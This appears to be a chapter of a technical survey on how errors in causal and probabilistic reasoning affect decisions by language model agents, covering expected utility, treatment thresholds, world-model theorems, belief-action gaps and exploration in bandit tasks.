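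Agents in ACED normally see only the latest result and their own notes, and this limited memory holds some of them back. With the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra repaired a system and explained it 56% of the time, up from 41% in its first run. The full history might not help with systems that have two independent causes of failure. No model repaired more than 6% of these. Fixing one cause restores part of the output, and an agent that takes this as success has no reason to look for the other.

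## How errors in conditional and causal inference affect decisions

An agent can repair a greenhouse with the wrong theory of why it failed, and a model can misjudge a risk and still give good advice. Whether an error does harm depends on the choice that somebody bases on it. Decision theory describes the link with the expected-utility rule. The person deciding gives each possible outcome y a number u(y), its utility, and takes the action a with the highest average:

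EU(a) = Σ_y P(y | do(a)) × u(y)

Regret is the expected utility of the best action minus the expected utility of the action taken. Calculating expected utility requires the interventional distribution because the person deciding sets the action. When the action can't affect the unknown, an ordinary conditional probability is enough. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the probability of rain given the forecast, with a utility that depends on both the weather and the umbrella.

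### The cost of the wrong kidney operation

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected utility of each kidney operation is its adjusted success rate, 83.3% for treatment A and 77.9% for treatment B. Someone who compares the raw rates, 78.0% for A and 82.6% for B, will choose B because they expect about 5 more successes per 100 patients than with A, but will get about 5 fewer. The regret, or the number of successes lost by choosing B over A, is 6.4 per 100 patients with small stones and 4.3 per 100 with large ones.

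The size of the raw gap doesn't predict the size of the loss. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) uses a similar table of 180 patients, in which B's raw success rate is only 2.5 points higher than A's. Weighting by the two patient groups in the table puts A ahead by 6.7 points. Adding more factors doesn't by itself fix the problem, since *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) constructs distributions in which the conclusion can keep reversing as an analyst adds them.

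The error can also be harmless, depending on the patient's utilities. Open surgery (A) leaves a larger wound than B. If avoiding the larger wound is worth 10 percentage points of success to a patient, A's expected utility falls to 73.3 and B is the better choice, so someone who relies on the raw rates happens to pick the right operation. If it is worth only 3 points, A is still better, and choosing B lowers expected utility by 2.4 points.

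### Errors that cross a threshold

Many decisions come down to whether a probability is high enough. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Treating a sick patient brings a benefit b, treating a healthy one has a cost c, and doing nothing counts as 0. Treatment is worthwhile if

p × b − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (b + c)

A wrong probability changes the decision only if it falls on the other side of this threshold from the right one. In the earlier example, a woman with a positive mammogram had about a 9% chance of cancer, but a model that ignores the base rate would give 91%. If a follow-up scan benefits a woman with cancer 49 times as much as it harms a healthy one, the threshold is 2%. Both probabilities are above it, so the error of 82 points doesn't change the decision to scan. If the decision is whether to operate, and the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold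 is 50%. The error would then lead to surgery, which would help about 9 of every 100 such women and harm the rest.

When an estimated probability falls on the wrong side of the treatment threshold, the expected loss from the wrong decision is (b + c) × |p − t|, where p is the true probability, t is the threshold, b is the benefit of treating someone who has the condition, and c is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. This loss can't exceed (b + c) times the error in the probability, so small errors do little harm relative to the stakes. If a model estimates 11% when the true probability is 9% and the threshold is 10%, the decision is wrong, but treating and not treating were almost equally good.

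A model can score well on a benchmark and still make errors that matter for a particular decision. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes a known equivalence between decision problems and proper scoring rules, which are scores that reward honest probabilities. The expected loss from a decision is a proper scoring rule, and every proper scoring rule is the loss from some decision. Squared error matches the loss of someone who is equally likely to face any threshold for acting between 0 and 1. Rounding every risk below 5% to zero barely worsens a model's squared error, but a doctor who relies on the model and acts on risks above 2% would miss every patient whose risk is between 2% and 5%.

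### Acts that are evidence but not causes

A person's habits can mislead in the same way as the doctors' choices did in the kidney data. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a question about a gene that causes both heart attacks and late waking. Suppose 20% of people carry it. Carriers wake late 80% of the time and have a 30% risk of a heart attack, while others wake late 30% of the time and have a 5% risk. Then the risk is 15% among late wakers and 7% among early risers. Someone who used these conditional probabilities to calculate expected utility would buy an alarm clock. But P(heart attack | do(wake early)) and P(heart attack | do(wake late)) are both 10%, so they would lose sleep without lowering their risk.

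Some questions of this type have no agreed answer. In one, two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One copy's choice is strong evidence of the other's but doesn't cause it. Evidential decision theorists use P(outcome | act) and cooperate, while causal decision theorists use P(outcome | do(act)) and defect. The paper measures how often two models give the same answer to these questions, so it doesn't show how often models choose badly. A model that treats its own guess as evidence, as in the padlock game, makes a related mistake when it updates its probabilities.

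### What good decisions reveal about causal knowledge

An agent can make good decisions in one setting without any causal knowledge, but it needs causal knowledge to do so across enough different settings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves this for agents that observe some variables and make a decision. The settings differ by interventions on any of the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it. An intervention may also apply in only a share of cases. The agent knows which intervention has occurred.

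If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect its utility. If its regret never exceeds a small δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, although the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

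The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a doctor might treat whenever the probability of a disease exceeds 50%. In a simulation, an experimenter gives the disease to a random share q of patients and leaves the others with their natural risk p, so the overall risk is q + (1 − q) × p. If the doctor starts treating when q reaches 37.5%, the natural risk must be 20%. If the experimenter then makes everybody smoke and the doctor starts treating at 28.6%, the natural risk has risen to 30%, so the experimenter can work out from the doctor's decisions how much smoking affects the disease.

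The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. Diagnosis fits this, but most treatment doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this assumption.
- The best decision depends on the environment's distribution, so that some changes call for a different decision.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, although the agent needn't observe them all.
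- The environment isn't finely tuned. If a variable affects only the spread of another and never its average, changing it may never alter the best decision. Such cases have measure zero.

"Learned a causal model" here means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The theorem doesn't show that a neural network stores anything like a causal graph, or that a language model could write the graph down.

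The theorem implies very little about an agent that does well only in familiar settings. In both coin worlds from earlier, Y always equals X in the records, so an agent that sees X and bets on Y can have zero regret without knowing which world it is in. Suppose someone sets X to 1 and sells a ticket that pays $1 if Y is 1. The ticket is worth $1 if Y copies X, but only 50 cents if both copy the hidden coin. In the hidden-coin world, an agent that pays 90 cents loses 40 cents per ticket on average, even if it had zero regret when it only observed X.

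Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms to make good decisions. An AI system without that knowledge must do badly after some change of this kind, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. A system that has to handle only a few kinds of change needs only part of the causal model.

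In Chen and colleagues' drone game, understanding and results were less closely connected. In the scenarios with the misleading antenna damage, scores on one measure of causal reasoning were 0.05 in failed runs and 0.42 in optimal ones. Agents with better designs tended to understand more, but even those with optimal designs often gave poor explanations.

### Agents that plan several steps ahead

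A sequel by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covers agents whose actions do change the environment. Such an agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its choices determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

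√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To find P, one can give the agent a goal with two incompatible ways to succeed. For example, the agent might have to predict at the start whether an unreliable door will open at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times, and succeed only if it is right. A capable agent will choose the more likely outcome, which shows whether the door opens more or less than about 30% of the time.

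For P = 50% and δ = 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and 7.5 points for goals of 101 steps. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound at 101 steps is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned about rare events, including disasters. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes needn't contain a world model.

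The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and doesn't change over time, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state. The last assumption rules out the kind of hidden confounder that might mislead a surgeon. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

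### Acting on a stated probability

A bad decision doesn't by itself show that the probabilities were wrong. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different combinations of beliefs and losses can explain the same choice. A doctor who doesn't treat a patient may put the risk at 5% and treat only above 10%, or put it at 30% and treat only above 50%. To distinguish these cases, researchers also have to ask the decision-maker for the probability.

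*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions on four medical problems. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave a probability of disease in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the stated probability captured all the model's information about a patient, adding the decision would not improve predictions of who has the disease. Adding it improved predictions for every model and problem, reducing squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. The reduction for GPT-5 was similar at minimal reasoning (6%) and high reasoning (5%).

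Part of this gap may be noise. If a model's answers vary between conversations, its decision is a second noisy measurement of the same uncertain judgement, and two measurements predict better than one even if the model is perfectly consistent on average.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for such noise by treating a model's belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they collected 16 answers, including a probability and 13 decisions. For the most capable models, one hidden number per case predicted the answers well. The stated probability alone accounted for more than 90% of that predictive power in the best models, but much less in weak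 ones.

For twelve of the decisions, the prompts described the same thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, the prompt either stated the threshold, said that missing a case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained nine points or lost one. A model that puts the probability at 15% should act in all three versions, since the bet gains 9 × 0.15 − 0.85 = 0.5 points on average. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, came closest to the instructed thresholds and was largely unaffected by the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet. Such a model might have the right probability and still turn down a good bet, although a risk-averse person might do the same.

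A model can also reach different probabilities for the same case. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they had written. A probability from one conversation is therefore an imperfect guide to a decision made in another. Like the coherence tests, these repeated runs measure consistency rather than accuracy.

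### Separating ignorance from inconsistency

When the true state is unknown, regret combines the loss from acting against the probabilities with the loss from not knowing the state. Suppose a patient has a 9% chance of having a disease, and treatment gives a benefit of 9 if the patient is sick and a harm of 1 if the patient is healthy. Treatment is worthwhile only above a probability of 10%, so the best choice is not to treat, which has an expected utility of 0. Treating has an expected utility of 0.81 − 0.91 = −0.10. With a perfect test, the doctor could treat only the sick, for an expected utility of 0.81. A doctor who treats everyone therefore has an expected regret of 0.91 per patient, of which 0.10 comes from failing to act on the probability and 0.81 from not knowing who is ill.

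In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this split to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers estimated its beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were less certain. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the loss due to not acting on beliefs from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

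The size of this improvement is doubtful. The inferred values predicted only 29% of moves in new cases before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the smaller gap may come from a better fit. More direct evidence comes from three cases where the model moved into a wall even though it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately.

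### Settling too early

An agent can also act sensibly on its current estimates but never collect the observations that would correct them. Researchers study this with bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payout rates and sees the result of only the chosen one. The player has to balance trying other options against using the best one so far.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) used five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Each press of a wrong button yields 0.2 fewer rewards on average, which adds up to 100 over 500 rounds for a player who never presses the best one.

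Always choosing the button with the best average so far is called a greedy strategy, and it often fails. Suppose a player tries every button once. The best button pays nothing with a probability of 40%, and at least one of the others pays out with a probability of 87%. If both happen, which is 35% of the time, the best button's average stays at 0 while another's stays above 0, and the player never presses the best one again. A standard algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, avoids this by choosing the highest value of

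average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times the player has tried that button. The second term grows for neglected buttons, so the algorithm eventually returns to them.

With a basic prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy strategy. It stopped choosing the best button after the early rounds in more than 60% of 20 runs. Only one of the prompts that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 produced satisfactory exploration. It gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average payout, and instructions to reason step by step. The same prompt failed with the raw history instead of the summary, so poor estimates of the averages probably caused some of the loss.

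Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined why Google's Gemma 2 models make poor decisions. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 27-billion-parameter version tried 65% of the buttons on average when it reasoned before each choice, and about 25% when it didn't. The 2-billion-parameter version tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards.

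The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The model often failed to act on correct calculations, whereas a program that always pressed the button with the highest calculated value would have been right 87% of the time.

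Making the model try every button once at the start brought its performance close to that of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, so it could use the information once it had it. Reinforcement learning also helped the smaller models. Adding a reward for trying new buttons during that training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Training on examples of UCB's choices also brought results close to UCB's.

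Language model agents settle too early when they choose between other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated 50 tasks in a row, choosing between a better and a worse peer each time. Across 30 runs, the agents usually committed to one peer within a few rounds and kept choosing it, and it was often the worse one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm mostly chose the better peer but occasionally tried the other. Choosing at random now and then would also help, but models rarely randomise properly without a tool.

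### Choosing what to observe

In a bandit problem, each choice both earns a reward and gives information about the options. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a game in which button presses earn nothing. One of four buttons is special and lights up red 90% of the time, while the others light up red 50% of the time and all four are otherwise green. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the special button. Some of the buttons may be unavailable in any round. The probability that a given button is special starts at 25%, and pressing it once raises this to 37.5% if the light is red or lowers it to about 6% if the light is green.

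The best strategy is to keep pressing the most probable button available and then name the most probable one. It wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, and the best language models did similarly. To find out why players fell short of the best strategy, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each would have won by drawing the right conclusion from the same presses. Across eight models, more reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

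More exploration would not have fixed this. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose its presses almost regardless of what it had seen, when it should have concentrated on the most promising button. The general problem is choosing observations badly, which can mean either too much variety or too little. (In ProteinWorld, wrong posteriors were another cause of poorly chosen experiments.)

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found that models' choices varied too little in a more realistic task. Five leading models chose batches of experiments from seven real datasets on proteins, chemical reactions and materials to find the best candidate. The models' reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but they kept choosing candidates similar to those already in the prompt. When the models used reasoning alone, how much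 they said they would explore was unrelated to how unusual their choices were.

Akke and colleagues also estimated the models' probabilities from their written reasoning and found that the probabilities moved too far in response to new data. Noise in such estimates can make even a perfect Bayesian seem to overreact, because an estimate that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, but the result held after they corrected for this. Prior knowledge of chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no set-up beat it on average.

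Turning on reasoning didn't make the agents' choices more varied. Giving them a statistical model that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate helped somewhat. The agents began to explore again when the researchers removed the history of earlier experiments from the prompt and used the statistical model to keep track of the data. This suggests that the agents could explore, but that the examples in the prompt biased their choices towards those examples.

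### Leaving the final choice to a program

An outside decision rule can prevent a model from ignoring its own probabilities. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built a system of this kind for choices such as which fruit a farmer should plant or which shares to buy:

1. The language model lists unknown factors that matter to the decision, such as the weather and prices, with a few possible values for each.
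2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program turns the ratings into probabilities.
3. It ranks combinations of actions and circumstances by how well they meet the user's goal, and a program fits a utility function to the rankings.
4. A program calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the highest.

This improved accuracy by up to 40% over other ways of prompting the same models, including step-by-step reasoning and majority voting. It also lets a user see whether a strange recommendation came from a strange forecast or a strange ranking. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* works backward, inferring a model's utilities from its decisions and stated probabilities.

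The decision rule can't correct errors in its inputs. Liu and colleagues treat the unknown factors as independent to keep the calculation manageable, although a drought often raises prices. If drought and high prices each have a probability of 30%, the program calculates a 9% probability that both happen, when the true figure could be as high as 30%. A crop that survives drought and sells well in a shortage would then look much less attractive than it is.

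The forecasts in DeLLMa also don't depend on the action. That is reasonable for one farmer, whose choice of fruit won't change the weather or the market. But a patient's recovery depends on the choice of operation, so the program needs P(success | do(treatment)) for each option. If the model supplies the raw success rates from the kidney table instead, the program will recommend treatment B, even though it calculates the expected utilities correctly from those rates.
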